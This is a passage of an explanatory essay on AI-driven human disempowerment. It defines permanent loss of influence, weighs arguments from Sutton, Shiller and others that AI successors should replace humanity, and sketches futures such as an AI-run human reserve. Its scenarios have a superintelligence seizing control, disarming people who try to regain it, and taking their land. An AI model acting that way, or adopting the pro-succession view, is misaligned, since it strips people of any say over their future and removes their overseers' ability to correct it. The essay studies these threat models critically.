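Timing might matter more to people now alive. Bostrom points out that if a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, unless medicine or cryonics had kept people from dying first. He doesn't endorse or reject this way of counting. On that view, most living people would be better off with an AI that shared its medicine, even if it took every star, than with one that left them the stars but withheld its medicine.

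### Losing influence for good

A loss of influence could be a catastrophe in its own right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to get it back. This could happen to a large and prosperous population. To have meaningful influence, people must be able to challenge AI's decisions and change its objectives and the rules it works under, but they don't have to supervise everything it does.

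By this definition, people are disempowered only if they cannot regain their influence, so depending on AI or losing control of it for a while does not count. Airline passengers can't fly the plane, but this is ordinary delegation because they can choose another airline and governments can ground the fleet.

If a loss of control must be permanent to count as a catastrophe, disempowerment is hard to recognise as one. People who had been powerless for three centuries might regain their influence in the next, and by the time the evidence was conclusive, it would be too late to act on it. An alternative is to judge the loss by how likely people are to recover from it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of regaining control, their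 potential would in one sense be intact, because they might still fulfil it, but the expected value of their future would be a millionth of what it would be if success were certain. A definition based on expected value could count this as a catastrophe immediately.

Whether people could realistically regain control also depends on how the AI would respond. If it would disarm them as soon as they started to succeed, their freedom to try would be poor evidence that they could recover. The possibility that the AI might one day choose to return control should not count as a way to regain it, because people would have no power over that choice.

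Conversely, a loss could be temporary and still be terrible. Suppose that AI shut people out for a million years and then broke down. In that time, the expansion of the universe would have put only about 0.02% of the reachable volume out of range, and even at the speed of light the AI couldn't have reached the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief", and the definition of permanent disempowerment wouldn't cover it either. Yet some 40,000 generations would have lived and died without any say in their future. Permanence is a reasonable test of whether humanity has lost its potential, but it leaves out much that matters to the people living through the loss.

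### Handing over to greater minds

Some people think humanity should accept being replaced by greater minds, or even welcome it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among ethical objections to worrying about AI. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea that AI successors might be desirable back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994.

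The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, predicts that the question will dominate world politics later this century. He calls superintelligent machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expects them to have trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity. He expects "Cosmists" to want to build them and "Terrans" to want to stop this because they fear for the human species. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he predicts a war between the two sides that kills billions. This figure is little more than a guess, because he gets it by extending a graph of political deaths, which totalled about 200 million in the twentieth century. He says he is both a Cosmist and a Terran.

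Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), is less torn. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) says people can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should then embrace it with courage and pride. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humans as they are now. He reasoned that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

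The last step of the argument is the weakest. The cleverest people don't generally run countries, although intelligence has helped humans dominate other animals. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good, as Sutton accepts. He welcomes it because he regards understanding intelligence as a great success for an ancient human project, and because he thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. He also warns against feeling entitled to a good future just because "we are here first", and says that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons.

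That is true of most individuals, but people have often won influence by acting together. If no human had any influence, there would be none for them to win. Patel answers the point about offspring by noting that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to learn that future generations would be Nazis. He suggests giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, without trying to plan their lives. Sutton asks whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doesn't think so, but says this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

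In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that artificial beings can use Earth's resources to live better lives. He reasons that people may soon be able to create such beings with whatever traits they choose, and that people have a strong moral reason to provide a much better world for future generations if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* similarly argues that building intelligent machines and then bringing about human extinction would be best for humans and the rest of life on Earth.

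One objection is that the successors might not experience anything. Bostrom describes a future in which unconscious machines have replaced people. That future might be very wealthy and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Even conscious successors could be much less happy than they might have been, or lack something else that matters. Nobody has a generally accepted test for consciousness in machines, so people might hand over the universe to machines without knowing whether those machines were conscious.

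Shiller's argument requires successors that people have deliberately designed to have good lives. Sutton's argument about power gives no reason to expect such successors, because the AIs best at gaining resources might care only about gaining more. Even a paperclip maximiser would count as a successor. An AI indifferent to people might still value other minds, but the sidelining argument gives no reason to think it would.

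Another objection is that living people have claims of their own, however good their successors' lives might be. Extinction might harm individuals relatively little if people freely chose to have no children, but it would harm them a great deal if AIs took their food and land. Sutton himself says that change should be voluntary, and a superintelligence that took no account of people would not ask for their consent.

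It is also unclear why good successors would need Earth. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that they could have almost everything else without displacing anyone. Someone who only wanted as many happy minds as possible might still say that Earth could support more of them without humans, but anyone who gives some weight to living people's claims could let them stay. The case for succession therefore supports handing over the rest of space much more strongly than it supports handing over Earth.

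The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, gives another reason to care about humanity's survival in particular. Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes making society more just, pursuing knowledge, developing art and raising children. He values the project's connection with the past as well as the quality of life at any one time. On this view, AIs could be part of the project if they continued it, but starting something unrelated, however magnificent, would not make up for its loss.

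### Three futures for the survivors

The positions lead to different conclusions about particular futures. Suppose first that a superintelligence keeps everyone in a large, well-run reserve. People have plenty of food, and the AI has cured most diseases. It also decides where the borders are, how many people can live there and which technologies they may use. The AI takes people into account, so they aren't irrelevant to it. But if they can never change the arrangement, they are permanently disempowered.

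Soares would probably consider the reserve nearly as great a loss as extinction. Its first residents might disagree, since they could live much longer than they would have without the AI. But they could not appeal if the AI changed the rules, and their descendants would live under limits they had never accepted. Much of what Adams values could continue, but people could make their society more just only as far as the AI allowed.

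Suppose people remain free on Earth and AIs have taken the rest of space. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, recalls a suggestion by Moravec that AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time. People would run their own governments and do their own research, but they could not settle beyond Earth. For most people alive now, this would hardly differ from the present, since nobody has ever lived permanently anywhere else.

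People would run their own civilisation but have no say in the far larger one around it, as in Bales's similar example, so whether they were permanently disempowered depends on which civilisation counts. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe if the AIs filled the rest of space with paperclips, but it might not be if they filled it with worthwhile lives. In roughly a billion years, the ageing Sun will also make even a free Earth too hot for people, who would then have to ask the AIs for somewhere else to live or for help cooling the planet.

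The last case is Chiang's (2000) very short story for *Nature*, written as a future journal editorial. "Metahumans" have taken over scientific research and share their results by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't use. No one has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists now practise hermeneutics, interpreting work they could not have produced. They decipher poor translations of metahuman papers and take devices apart to learn how they work. Some study a huge particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a neutrino detector that they also don't understand.

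4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a physics blog post, calls this picture of science "oddly familiar". Most people already rely on discoveries that they couldn't have made and can't follow, though today some other human can explain them, whereas in the story even the most brilliant humans are baffled.

Humans have lost little else. The economy is one of abundance, and the editorial says that humans are in no danger of extinction. Metahumans begin as human embryos that receive a gene therapy, so they may fulfil humanity's potential in Bostrom's sense. The loss of influence may not be permanent either. The editorial suggests that human research could find a way for adults to upgrade their minds gradually, which metahumans might never think of because they tend to be unaware of human concerns. It ends by arguing that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans were no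 smarter than its readers. But those inventors only had to create greater minds, while their successors would have to catch up with those minds.

Parents in the story can choose the therapy for their children, but almost none do any more. A child who had it would either grow up incomprehensible to them or miss out on metahuman culture, a severe deprivation for a metahuman. The story gives a believable reason why people might care more about staying close to their children than about having a share in a greater future, even after thinking carefully about both. Because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of what real parents would choose.
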